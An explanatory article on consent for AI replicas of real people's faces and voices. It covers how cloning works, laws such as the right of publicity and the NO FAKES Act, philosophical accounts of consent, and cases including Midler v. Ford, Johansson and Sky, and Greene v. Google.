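# Consent mechanisms for AI copies of real people's faces and voices

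## Digital replicas and the people involved in making them

A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated image, video or sound recording that is readily identifiable as a particular real person. A voice clone is a digital replica of someone's voice, which software makes from recordings of them. Statutes word the definition of a digital replica slightly differently. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office counted anything made or altered with any digital technology to depict a person "realistically but falsely", and used "deepfake" as a synonym. Neither term implies wrongdoing. The country singer Randy Travis, who has had limited speech since a stroke, used generative AI to release his first song in over a decade. Jennifer Wexton, then a member of Congress, shared a model of her voice as it had sounded before a degenerative illness affected it.

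Travis and Wexton agreed to the copying. In 2023, Tom Hanks objected to a dental plan advertisement that used an AI version of him without his consent. Consent mechanisms are the ways developers, unions and lawmakers try to require the person's agreement, including checks inside products, opt-in features, contract terms and statutes. All of them have to deal with the fact that the software needs at most a recording or a picture of the person, who does not have to be present.

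### How software copies a voice

*Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) divides ordinary text-to-speech software into three parts. A text-analysis stage determines how to pronounce the words, an acoustic model sets the rhythm, pitch and timbre, and a vocoder converts the result into an audible waveform. Cloning adds a speaker encoder, a neural network that converts a recording into a list of numbers called a speaker embedding. The embedding describes how the voice sounds and contains little information about what was said.

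The process then runs like this:

1. Someone supplies a recording. Tortoise TTS, an openly available speech generator, works from three to ten seconds of sometimes noisy audio, according to *A Lightweight Pipeline for Noisy Speech Voice Cloning and Accurate Lip Sync* (2025).
2. The speaker encoder converts the recording into an embedding.
3. The user types whatever the voice is to say.
4. The generator produces speech for that text, with the embedding steering it towards the target voice.

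Zero-shot cloning systems can copy a voice that was absent from their training data. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) describes one such system, YourTTS, which needs only the embedding of a single utterance from the new speaker. The older approach, speaker adaptation, retrains some or all of the model on the target's recordings, and Azzuni and El Saddik put the upper limit for its "few-shot" form at five minutes of audio. Somebody has to set up that retraining for each person, so a company that does it for customers has an obvious opportunity to ask about consent. Zero-shot cloning can remove that opportunity because the user only has to upload a recording and click.

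Embeddings also let software compare voices. It treats each list of numbers as an arrow and measures the angle between two of them: cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which equals 1 when the arrows point the same way. Speaker-matching software, which judges whether the same person is speaking in two recordings, commonly relies on these scores. People who build voice clones use them too. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) describes a video generator that was given a cloned voice from a short reference recording. The researchers graded the result with three separate speaker-verification networks, and it scored higher than five dedicated cloning systems. A high score therefore shows that two recordings sound like the same person, but not that the person spoke both.

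Human listeners are also unreliable at detecting cloned voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) summarises experiments by Barrington and colleagues (2025) with clones from a commercial product. Participants took the clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. In an earlier experiment by Mai and colleagues (2023), listeners caught about 73% of fakes, and hearing examples beforehand barely helped. These results depend on the generator used, and generators have improved since.

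### How software copies a face

For most people, a face replica starts with a photograph. The user supplies the photograph and a text prompt, and the generator produces a video in which the face stays the same from frame to frame. These methods developed much as methods for copying voices did. *Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation via Agentic Enhancement and Semantic Repair* (2026) traces a move from methods that retrained the model for each person to methods that skip the retraining. *Stand-In* (2025), for example, passes the photograph through the video model's compression network, so that the picture and the video frames share one numerical format, and the model can use the picture while it generates the frames. The researchers also applied the method to face swapping, which puts one person's face on another's body.

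A single picture shows a head from only one angle, so methods that rely on it can lose the likeness when the head turns. *FaithfulFaces* (2026) is an attempt to fix this while still using one image. A profile photo is thus already usable for making a replica, and researchers are working on the remaining defects.

Famous people can also be copied without a user uploading anything. A model trained on captioned pictures from the internet will have processed a film star's face many times alongside the star's name, and may reproduce the face when a user types the name. A toolmaker who wants to ask for permission can then identify the star only from the prompt or the finished picture.

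### Who takes part

- The depicted person is the real person whose face or voice the replica copies. Celebrities get the press coverage, but scammers have also cloned an attorney's son to ask the father for $9,000 in bail, and pupils have made explicit images of classmates.
- The user operates the tool. Wexton was in effect both the customer and the depicted person; very often these are two people.
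- The toolmaker builds the generator, or runs it as a service, and writes the terms that users accept.
- The platform is the social network, streaming service or website where an audience meets the replica. Some companies are toolmaker and platform at once.
- An employer or record label may hold hours of good recordings and a contract with the person in them. The U.S. Copyright Office found that such contracts range from grants limited to a period or a single performance to exclusive assignments in perpetuity.
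- Heirs come in when the depicted person has died. By mid-2024, 27 US states gave them some say.

A user might receive a ten-second voice message from a colleague about a late train and upload it to a cloning site. The site asks the user to tick a box that reads, in substance, "I have this person's permission", and click "I agree". Ticking the box is an attestation, the user's own statement that the depicted person has agreed, and the site requires nothing more. The user has now accepted the toolmaker's terms, but the colleague has not agreed to anything or heard from the site, and may never learn that it exists.

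When a user ticks a box to confirm that they have consent to copy a voice, the toolmaker can't tell whether the voice is the user's own, that of a colleague who agreed over lunch, or that of a colleague who was never asked. Stricter wording doesn't solve this, because the toolmaker has still asked only the user. The same problem arises if the user is an employer uploading an employee's message, which may be stored on the company phone system. If the person recorded did agree informally, whether that is enough depends on what they understood and how free they were to refuse.

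### Four points at which someone can demand permission

The earliest point to check for consent is before the copy exists. A consent check is any step a user must pass before a product will copy a real face or voice. It may be as simple as ticking a box, or it may require the depicted person to take part, as OpenAI required for the opt-in likeness feature of its video app Sora. A check that works prevents unauthorized copies from being made, so none have to be removed later. But toolmakers run these checks only if they choose to or are obliged to, and no toolmaker is in a position to check a user who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer.

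Permission can also be given separately for each use. A publisher that clones a narrator's voice for an audiobook could have the clone read an advertisement the next day without contacting the narrator, who agreed to the cloning but not obviously to the advertisement. Contracts are the main way to control such uses, with clauses that limit the period, project and context. They assume that the two sides know each other and that one of them keeps track of how the replica is used, and they don't help a colleague whose voice is cloned from voice messages without any contract.

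The U.S. Copyright Office recommended that Congress penalise distributing an unauthorised replica or making it available, but not creating one. Liability would also have required actual knowledge that the material was a replica of a particular individual and that the individual had not authorised it. Under such a rule, a user could clone a colleague's face or voice and keep the file on a laptop without being liable. The NO FAKES Act, the main federal bill on the subject, would make people and companies liable for producing an unauthorised replica as well as for distributing one, according to Donaldson's summary (2026), *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*.

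The last mechanism is notice and takedown, which requires a platform to remove material after the affected person complains. The Take It Down Act already gives social media companies and other websites 48 hours to remove intimate imagery, authentic or synthetic, once a victim asks, as CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. NO FAKES would require platforms to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The person depicted can start the process without the user's cooperation, but they have to find the replica first, and by then it may have done its damage. One sexually explicit fake of Taylor Swift drew 47 million views on X before the company suspended the account that posted it.

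Some harms bypass the later points. In a case that became public in early 2024, fraudsters used replicas of a multinational firm's executives and staff on a video call to persuade an employee to pay out $25.6 million. They posted nothing on a public platform, and the colleagues whose faces they used had no chance to complain until the money was gone. Of the four points, only a check before the copying could have stopped the call, and only if the fraudsters' tool had run one.

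### The right of publicity, and why copyright does not do the job

The right of publicity, which most US states now recognise in some form, lets a person control commercial use of their name, face or voice. It predates generative AI by decades. A federal appeals court coined the phrase in 1953 in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps*, a dispute between two chewing-gum companies. The right grew out of privacy law, which suited people who wanted to be left alone but served actors and athletes poorly, because they wanted to be seen and paid. Its reach varies a great deal. The game-show host Vanna White could sue Samsung over a robot in a blonde wig and a gown because the robot evoked her, but the Texas statute protects only the dead and the Arizona statute only soldiers. The most important limit here is that many states require a commercial use. A colleague whose face or voice was cloned might have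 a good claim under those laws if the clone appeared in an advertisement, but not if it was used in an office prank.

Copyright does not protect a person's voice, though people often assume it does. It protects works fixed in a recording, a photograph or a film, and a voice is not a work. When the singer Bette Midler sued Ford over a sound-alike in a commercial, the appeals court wrote in 1988 that "A voice is not copyrightable," although it found that she could still sue under California law. Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, the owner of a sound recording controls the actual sounds captured in it but has no claim against an independently made recording that merely imitates them. A voice clone that reads out a new sentence produces new sounds. Feeding the original file into the software may raise a separate copyright question, but any claim would belong to the file's owner, which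 in commercial music is often the label.

Section 114(b) has also raised the worry that if federal law permits imitation of a recording, states might not be allowed to forbid imitation of a voice. Courts have split on this. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, twice let singers' claims go ahead, while a federal court in Michigan threw out a claim by the band the Romantics over its "distinctive sound" in a video game. The U.S. Copyright Office considers the worry misplaced because Congress meant to limit copyright, not to take away people's rights in their own voices. That seems the better reading, and the Michigan case was more about the sound of one copyrighted song than about anyone's voice. Even so, legislators in New York and Louisiana cautiously copied the exemption for imitations into their own replica laws, which narrowed those laws.

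### Main events, 2023 to late 2026

- April 2023: "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with unauthorised AI vocals in the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, draws over fifteen million views on social media.
- December 2023: the actors' union SAG-AFTRA ratifies a contract with the film and television producers that includes terms on digital replicas.
- February 2024: the Federal Communications Commission declares cloned voices in robocalls illegal, after a fake Joe Biden discouraged people from voting in a primary.
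- March 2024: Tennessee extends its right of publicity to simulated voices with the ELVIS Act.
- July 2024: the Copyright Office calls for a federal law on the same day that senators introduce a bipartisan replica bill, as Rothman (2024) noted in *Copyright Office Calls for Congressional Action on Digital Replicas*.
- May 2025: President Trump signs the Take It Down Act, a date given in UA.News' *Paris Hilton urges US House to pass deepfake bill*.
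- January 2026: the Senate passes the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue.
- June 2026: the Senate Judiciary Committee advances NO FAKES unanimously, as announced in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026).
- November 2026: the head of the talent agency CAA is still pressing Congress to pass NO FAKES, according to Galindo (2026), in *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, and the House has yet to vote on DEFIANCE.

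## What counts as consent, and how it differs from a preference

Consent is an act by which a person waives a claim against someone else. A homeowner has a claim that strangers stay out of the house. Inviting one to dinner waives that claim for that guest and that evening. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (1996) likened consent to magic because one person's decision changes what another person may do. In her examples, consent turns a battery into a handshake, a theft into a gift, and a commercial appropriation of someone's name and likeness into a biography.

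Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a mental act or an outward one. For Hurd, a person consents once she intends that the other person do the thing in question, and saying so only tells him about a permission that already exists. On the rival view, which *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) calls behavioural, she has to do something, such as speaking or signing. The disagreement matters less for replicas than one might expect, because a toolmaker can't inspect anybody's mind and Hurd accepts that the law may have practical reasons to demand visible behaviour. On both views, the depicted person must be the one who consents, so when a user ticks a box to confirm that a colleague agreed, the tick is at best a report of the colleague's consent.

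### The conditions of valid consent

People can say yes without validly consenting. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) traces the usual conditions for valid consent to medicine, where ethicists since the 1970s have asked for the capacity to decide, adequate information and a voluntary choice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also requires consent to be specific, so a person must agree to something definite.

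- Competence is the ability to make a meaningful choice. Hurd holds that youth, insanity, involuntary intoxication and extreme provocation defeat it, just as they excuse a wrongdoer from blame. It is tempting to think that giving up a right takes more autonomy than being liable for violating someone else's, but Hurd regards this as a double standard.
- An informed person knows what they are agreeing to. Someone who reads a script aloud to test a microphone hasn't agreed to a voice clone, because they don't know that the software will produce sentences they never spoke.
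- A voluntary choice is one the person could have refused. Threats from another person defeat it. Bargaining pressure is a harder case, and performers' unions try to deal with it by contract.
- The object is the particular thing the person permits. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, points out that agreeing to sex doesn't include agreeing to a recording of it, which is why a hidden camera in a rented flat wrongs a couple who consented to everything else. In the same way, someone who poses for a photograph hasn't thereby agreed to a video that a generator makes from it. A replica that talks back needs wider permission still. *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* separates control over a likeness from control over the relationships other people can have with it.

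### Liking the result, and agreeing to it

De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, mentions a husband who made a deepfake of his wife appearing on a famous late-night show. Suppose he didn't ask her, but she would have loved the idea. He predicted her preference correctly, but she hadn't decided anything about the video because she didn't know he was planning one.

Suppose a man lets his sister make an AI video of him giving a wedding toast in Italian, to play once at the reception. She does exactly that, but he hates how smug he looks. He can ask her not to play it, and a decent sister would agree, but he can't complain that she made it without permission. If she had made him toast a political party instead, he could make that complaint even if he found the video funny, because he hadn't agreed to it.

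A preference is a state of liking or wanting. It can exist without anyone knowing about it and can change when the person sees the result. Consent is a decision about what somebody else may do, and people sensibly consent to things they don't enjoy. Kirkpatrick holds in *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) that a person can even consent to a deepfake that will harm them.

Whether the husband did anything wrong is disputed. De Ruiter allows deepfakes made without the depicted person's "known, foreseeable, or probable disapproval", a test the husband passes. Kirkpatrick would say he did wrong, and argues by analogy. A owes B £50 and intends to pay. Before A can write the cheque, B steals the chequebook, forges A's signature and pays himself exactly £50. The amount is right and A wanted B to have it, but B has still wronged A, because it was for A to authorise the payment.

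The analogy is imperfect because a cheque works only if it appears to come from the account holder, whereas a family joke doesn't need to pass for the wife's own performance. If the husband wronged her, the wrong was slight. But he knew her well, unlike a stranger who has her photograph. A rule that permits whatever the person depicted wouldn't mind leaves the judgement to whoever wants to make the video, who has an obvious reason to decide that they wouldn't mind.

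Failure to object is weaker evidence than a prediction by someone who knows the person, because people can't object to something they haven't heard of. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that Pistilli and Trevelin discuss, collected billions of pictures from social media and other websites without telling the people in them, so their silence at the time was not evidence of consent. Kirkpatrick notes that posting a picture publicly does not give others a general licence to use it. Silence can count as consent when someone has announced what will happen, everyone understands that silence means yes, and refusing is easy. A chair who says "I'll record this meeting unless anyone minds" comes close to meeting these conditions.

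### The argument for requiring consent

The case for making the depicted person's permission a condition runs as follows:

1. A realistic replica makes a person appear to say or do things.
2. People have a claim over who makes them appear to say or do things.
3. Only the person's own act waives that claim.
4. A user's wish is not such an act, and neither is a system's guess about what the person would want.
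5. So anyone who makes a realistic replica without the depicted person's consent infringes a claim that the person still holds.

Critics have challenged each step, and some of the challenges do more damage than others.

#### Replicas that fool nobody

One might deny that a replica makes anyone *appear* to do anything if the audience knows it is fake. De Ruiter discusses two examples that need not leave viewers with a false belief. In a well-known video, Barack Obama insults Donald Trump until a split screen reveals the actor Jordan Peele supplying the words. In a malaria campaign, David Beckham "speaks" nine languages, recognisably in other people's voices.

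A face can be shown doing something that nobody believes happened. De Ruiter quotes women who found themselves in deepfake pornography and knew it was fake. One described panicking when she saw her own face reacting and moving, and wanting to shout that it wasn't her. A label would have kept viewers from being misled, but the video would still have shown her face.

Painters and cartoonists are a harder case, because they also show people doing things they never did. Kirkpatrick argues that a painter interprets the subject through the painter's own skill, while a generator processes the subject's biometric data into a new performance. But software that turns a photograph into a crude cartoon processes the same data, and the result doesn't look like a recording of anyone. Realism seems a better test than method. De Ruiter limits her proposed right to "hyper-realistic footage", which excludes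 most drawings. Parody and news reporting need separate treatment even when they are realistic.

#### Replicas that nobody sees

De Ruiter bases the claim on two ideas. The first is Kant's principle that nobody may use another person merely as a means. The second is the phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty's view that people *are* their bodies rather than owning them, which helps explain why the theft of a face feels different from the theft of property. She calls the result a right to digital self-representation. It forbids realistic manipulation of people's faces or voices in ways they would object to, but it doesn't let them dictate everything that others show of them online.

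Carl Öhman's "pervert's dilemma" challenges this claim. In the case Kirkpatrick takes from Öhman, someone uses another person's public photographs to make a pornographic deepfake, with technology that guarantees nobody else, including that person, will ever learn of it. Öhman expects most people to call this wrong. Yet most people don't condemn private sexual fantasies, and it is hard to see how the video harms its subject any more than a fantasy would.

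Öhman looks at the wider system, in which deepfake pornography overwhelmingly targets women and contributes to their degradation, even when a particular file stays on one laptop. Kirkpatrick accepts that this explains much of what is bad about the practice, but thinks that a rich, straight, white man depicted in the same way would also have a complaint, which Öhman's explanation doesn't account for.

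Story and Jenkins (2023), whom Kirkpatrick also discusses, argue that people have a right that others not tamper with their social identity, meaning roughly who they are in their relations with other people. A video that never leaves its maker's laptop doesn't affect those relations, so they concede that it is "not obvious" that someone who makes such a video and guards it for private use does anything inherently wrong.

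Kirkpatrick replies with the idea of a bare wronging, an act that wrongs someone without harming their welfare. A trespasser who walks through an empty house without disturbing anything has still wronged the owner. Kirkpatrick distinguishes a deepfake from a fantasy, which stays in the mind, because a deepfake is an object in the world that someone built out of another person's identity. Benn reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. A fake sex video can't violate a person's privacy, Benn argues, because it reveals nothing about their actual private life, but making pornography of someone requires their consent, even when it's made by altering a photograph. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, find a form of objectification in videos that fuse parts of different women into pliable characters who can't consent to anything.

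None of this will persuade a reader who sees the private video as just a more vivid fantasy, and Kirkpatrick admits to "a genuine intuition stalemate" here. The claim is therefore more secure for replicas that people share than for those they keep to themselves. The U.S. Copyright Office's advice to penalise distribution but not creation fits that difference. The stalemate matters less for a company that runs a generator. Öhman stipulates guaranteed secrecy in a thought experiment, but a real user can send the file to anyone, so the company has a reason to ask for permission before making it even if Story and Jenkins are right.

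Some private uses also suggest that the claim can be overridden. *Promising for patients or deeply disturbing?* examines therapy that uses a deepfake of the perpetrator to treat a survivor of sexual violence. Requiring the perpetrator's permission would be perverse. The best reply is that a person can have a claim and a much stronger interest can still outweigh it, but very few users of voice-cloning software can point to such an interest.

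#### Deciding on someone's behalf

Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when they operate on unconscious patients, assuming the patients would want to live. They do this because they can't ask, can't wait, and are acting for the patients' benefit. Hypothetical consent is harder to justify for cloning a colleague's voice for a birthday video, because the person making the video can usually ask and wait for an answer. When someone can't answer, because they have died or are a small child, the law may let heirs or parents decide, but that exception needs its own justification.

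Hurd's view that consent is a mental state has a strange result. If the wife on the late-night show had privately resolved that her husband should make exactly that video, she would have consented without telling him. This doesn't help people who guess, because the husband would still have acted without good reason to think he had her consent. A general fondness for silly videos wouldn't count as consent, since Hurd requires an intention about the specific act.

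#### Very good guesses

The remaining step will become harder to justify as software gets better at predicting people. A system with access to years of someone's messages might predict quite reliably which jokes they would enjoy. Constant requests for permission can also cause what Pistilli and Trevelin call "consent fatigue", in which people approve whatever appears on the screen because they are tired of being interrupted. A good prediction might then reflect what someone wants more accurately than their own click.

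This is a serious point against badly designed requests, but it doesn't turn a prediction into a waiver, any more than a bank's accurate forecast of a customer's spending lets the bank spend the money. The user and the toolmaker also save time by not asking, but the depicted person bears the mistakes. If a system acts only when it predicts a yes, and 95% of those predictions are correct, 50,000 of every million replicas would make people appear in something they would have refused. A depicted person who finds the requests tiresome can give standing permission for the uses they don't mind, and that would be their own act.

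A user's wish to make the replica is even less of a waiver, because the user is the person who needs permission.

### Why consent may not be enough

Valid consent removes the depicted person's complaint but not anyone else's. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician whose campaign, with his consent, secretly orders a fake recording of him abusing a minority in order to raise ethnic tension and win votes. The recording is recognisably fake so that he can disown it. Nobody has wronged the politician, but the recording is still plainly wrong. Benn likewise allows that pornography may harm people other than those it depicts.

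Hurd calls some of these cases "stained permission", in which the consenting person gives up any right that the other person not act, but the act remains in some sense wrong. In a later essay, *The Normative Force of Consent* (2024), Hurd sorts theories of consent into eight kinds. On two of them, consent only prevents the person who gave it from complaining later about something that may still be a serious wrong, while on the other six it removes an obligation the other person had. Dempsey holds that consent affects only whether the act wrongs *the consenting person*. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, writing about digital duplicates of real people, likewise hold that consent is not enough by itself. A consent check can therefore work perfectly and still let through a replica that defrauds or defames a third party.

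### Permission given once, and output without end

Pistilli and Trevelin argue that the usual form of consent suits generative AI badly even when it is freely given, because a person agrees once to a system that can keep producing new material indefinitely. They divide the difficulty into a scope problem, a temporality problem and an "autonomy trap".

The scope problem is that nobody can foresee what a generator will produce. Their example is a voice actor who provides recordings for audiobook narration. A model trained on those recordings could also make the actor's voice deliver hate speech, endorse a candidate or give financial advice. They conclude that informed consent becomes impossible.

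That conclusion is too strong. Informed consent has never required a list of every outcome. Someone who lends a friend a car for the weekend doesn't know which roads the friend will take, and the permission is still valid, though it doesn't cover a bank robbery because the car wasn't lent for that. The voice actor can likewise agree to audiobook narration and nothing else. The example does count against a single permission for anything the voice might ever say, because nobody giving it can have much idea what they are agreeing to.

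The temporality problem is that people can't effectively take their consent back. Once a model has trained on someone's data, its influence is spread through the model's parameters, and removing it may require retraining. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which tries to remove particular data with less computation, but Pistilli and Trevelin doubt it will work well at scale. They add that generated material may end up in the training data of later models, moving further and further from the original agreement.

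This holds for a film star whose face a model learned from thousands of captioned pictures, but much less for a colleague whose voice a zero-shot system copies from one uploaded message. In the colleague's case, the service can delete the recording and the speaker embedding without changing the model. Retraining would not recall copies that users have already downloaded.

The autonomy trap is the weakest of the three. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that a person who consents may be using their autonomy to authorise a system that later reduces it, by limiting their choices or presenting them in ways contrary to their values. They mention voice actors who recorded for specific projects and later found synthetic versions of their voices in unauthorised advertisements and political messages. But the actors hadn't consented to those uses, so the example is a reason to enforce the limits of the permission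 they gave. A real trap would be a contract in which the actor knowingly signed away the rights to every future use, and people can limit their own future choices that way without any AI.

Pistilli and Trevelin also report Catherine Flick's proposal to treat informed consent as a "waiver of normative expectations" rather than as an exercise of individual autonomy. They think this proposal may suit AI better. It fits their example of the voice actor rather well. The actor expects that nobody will make their voice say things they never said, and waives that expectation for audiobooks but not for advertisements or political endorsements. A publisher who wants either of those has to ask again.

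## When an AI output is a copy of a particular person

A consent rule has to determine whose consent is needed. If a user uploads a colleague's voice message to a cloning site, it is obviously the colleague's. The answer is much less obvious when a company releases a synthetic voice that a famous actress says is hers and the company says is someone else's.

An output is identifiable if something ties it to one particular real person. There are at least three rival tests for this:

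- Source: the maker copied this person's recordings or pictures.
- Intent: the maker meant the output to evoke this person, whatever materials went into it.
- Recognition: people who hear or see the output take it for this person.

The three tests often give the same answer. A scammer who clones a man's voice to ask the man's father for bail money has copied the son's recordings, wants the father to think he is hearing his son, and usually succeeds. But a hired impressionist can evoke a singer without copying any recording, and a poor clone can use someone's recordings and sound like no one in particular. Listeners may also mistake a person's natural voice for a celebrity's. The source test is also harder to apply to models trained on thousands of speakers, because someone's recordings can be in the training data without the output resembling that person more than anyone else.

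### Midler v. Ford

The US rule on imitated voices comes from a case about a human soundalike. In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam made nineteen television commercials for Ford using popular songs of the seventies. It wanted the original singers, and hired soundalikes for the ten songs where it couldn't get them. Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down as soon as he heard the job was a commercial. The agency then went to Ula Hedwig, who had been Midler's backup singer for ten years, played her Midler's record of "Do You Want To Dance", and told her to sound as much like it as possible. The agency had a licence for the song and didn't use Midler's name or picture.

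A trial judge compared this conduct to that of "the average thief", but found no legal principle against imitating a voice and ruled for Ford and the agency. The federal appeals court reversed. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, Judge Noonan (1988) found no unfair competition, because Midler didn't do television commercials and the defendants weren't competing with her. California's right of publicity statute, section 3344, didn't help Midler either, because it covers the use of a person's voice and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. But under the state's common law, sellers commit a wrong when they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The court expressly declined to say that every imitation in an advertisement is unlawful.

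The common-law rule therefore requires a plaintiff to show intent and fame, but not that anyone copied a recording. Intent was unusually easy to prove in Midler's case because the agency had asked for her first, and at the later trial company officials conceded that Hedwig had been told to imitate her, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). *Right to Publicity*, a set of University of Oregon course notes, puts Midler's award at $400,000. The singer Tom Waits won $2.6 million, including punitive damages and legal fees, after a radio commercial for Doritos imitated his raspy voice. Judge Boochever recounts Waits's award in the 1992 appeal, in which the defendants challenged the Midler rule.

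### Sky and Scarlett Johansson

In May 2024 Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of using a voice "eerily similar" to hers for ChatGPT, after she had turned down an offer to voice the product. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that her closest friends couldn't tell the difference. On the day of the release OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her", which is also the title of a 2013 film in which Johansson played an AI companion.

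OpenAI replied that the voice, called Sky, belonged to a different professional actress using her natural voice. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) states that the company put out a casting call in May 2023 and recorded the actors in June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice that September, and contacted her team again on 10 May 2024, three days before the company introduced its new model. OpenAI paused Sky on 19 May, after letters from Johansson's lawyers and without a court ruling.

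There is good evidence that OpenAI did not copy Johansson's voice. For *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show*, The Washington Post reviewed documents and brief recordings of the first voice test by the actress who voiced Sky, and her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. The actress's agent said OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or the film *Her* to her.

Intent is harder to rule out, since the agent could report only what the actress had heard. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) pointed out that it was still unknown whether Altman had privately suggested Johansson as an inspiration to the people who ran the casting. OpenAI said he hadn't followed the casting closely. His one-word post also suggests that a company could cast a voice without intending an imitation and later be happy for the public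 to hear a film star in it. Midler doesn't settle whether that would count as deliberate imitation.

NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to compare Sky's voice with those of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky's than 98% of them, so roughly a dozen were at least as close. The software often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar to Sky than Johansson was. The laboratory concluded that Sky's and Johansson's voices were "similar but likely not identical", and a second expert comparison, reported in IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson's real voice* (2024), found no match. The public still heard Johansson, probably because the film and Altman's post had led them to expect her.

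Sky's actress, who stayed anonymous, said the backlash felt personal because this was "just my natural voice". If recognition alone were enough to require consent, Johansson could decide whether another woman may license her own voice, which seems wrong. Such a rule would also be hard to follow, because a developer can't ask a person whose resemblance comes to light only after release, whereas someone who copies or imitates a person generally knows whom to ask. Recognition is better treated as evidence of copying or intent, and as a reason for a company to reconsider a voice once people point out the likeness.

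### Greene v. Google

David Greene, who hosted NPR's *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade, sued Google in January 2026 over NotebookLM, a product that turns a user's documents into a podcast with two synthetic hosts. Greene's *Complaint* (2026) relies on all three tests. It alleges that Google trained the male host on recordings of him, deliberately made the host sound like him, and led ordinary listeners to believe they were hearing him. It alleges the deliberate similarity "regardless of the precise technical means used", so that claim could survive even if he can't prove that Google trained on his recordings.

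To show that people recognize his voice in the host, Greene cites journalists and users who contacted him, and a review on the website of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, that compared the host to him by name. To show that his voice was copied, he relies on a forensic company whose software gave a confidence score of 53 to 60% on a scale from -100 to 100. The company treats anything above 50 as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. It also found little or no similarity between the synthetic host and other NPR presenters, which counts against the idea that the host just has a public-radio manner. The company's chief executive concluded that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice, but an actor who happened to sound like Greene might score just as high.

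A Google spokesperson called the allegations "baseless" and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the male voice came from a paid professional actor the company had hired. If that is true, the claim under section 3344 looks weak, because the court in Midler treated a soundalike's voice as the soundalike's own. The common-law claim would then depend on whether Google chose the actor because he sounded like Greene or directed him to sound like Greene, which the spokesperson's answer leaves open.

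No court has decided any of this. In March 2026 Google moved the case from state to federal court, arguing that Greene's complaint was really about copied recordings and that federal copyright law therefore displaced his state claims. On 23 July, Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument and sent the case back to state court (*Order Granting Motion to Remand*, 2026). In his view the claims concern NotebookLM's output, not the recordings that Google may have fed into it, and copyright doesn't cover a voice. Google had argued that Midler involved a human mimic, but Breyer said the decision was about voice imitation generally and called Greene's claims "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor". He did not rule on Google's motion to dismiss.

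Breyer noted in the order that copyright law would displace Greene's unfair competition claim to the extent that it rested on the copying itself. Proof of copying may be a plaintiff's most persuasive evidence, but a claim that relies too heavily on it can become a copyright claim, which belongs to whoever owns the recordings. Such proof is also hard to get from outside the company, unless the plaintiffs supplied the recordings themselves, as the voice actors in *Lehrman v. Lovo* say they did.

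### Can software prove whose voice it is?

*A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, July 2026) tested how far similarity scores can settle disputes over whether an AI voice is a copy of a particular person's. The study used 56,568 clips of three to four seconds, about 63 hours in total, from recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors. Most of the recordings were demo reels from the actors' agencies.

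For each clip, the software computed a speaker embedding and looked for the most similar other clip. If that clip belonged to a different actor, Kato counted a misidentification. The right actor was always in the collection, so every error was avoidable in principle. In test groups of 497 actors, a combination of four general-purpose speaker models got 3.9% of clips wrong, and better scoring methods reduced this to 2.6%. When the software could match a clip to the right actor only through a different recording, the error rate was 13.0%. The 13.0% figure is more relevant to a lawsuit, because the disputed audio rarely comes from the same session as the sample.

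Kato calls the remaining error a floor because recalibration and several more sophisticated ways of comparing the embeddings reduced it but did not eliminate it. A model trained specifically on Japanese voice actors had a lower error rate within a recording (1.4%) but not across recordings (13.9%). The errors occur partly because trained voices are similar to one another, but more because one actor may perform narration, dialogue and several characters, so two clips of the same person can sound less alike than clips of two different people.

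Matching was less reliable for clones. Kato cloned 120 of the actors with an openly available system and used real speech to set the threshold score for a match. With a common speaker model trained on English, 32% of the clones scored too low to match the actor they came from, and 19% matched a different actor most closely, with a score above the threshold. A stricter threshold cut these false matches to 0.3%, but the software then recognised the right actor in only 14% of clones. The model trained on voice actors did much better on the same clones, missing the right actor in 18% and matching the wrong one in 1.5%.

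Kato also generated 60 voices from written descriptions, with no reference recording. Ten matched a real actor on the English-trained model and seven on the Japanese one. Coincidence looks more likely than memorisation because no invented voice matched on both models, though the generator might have memorised some actors from its undisclosed training data.

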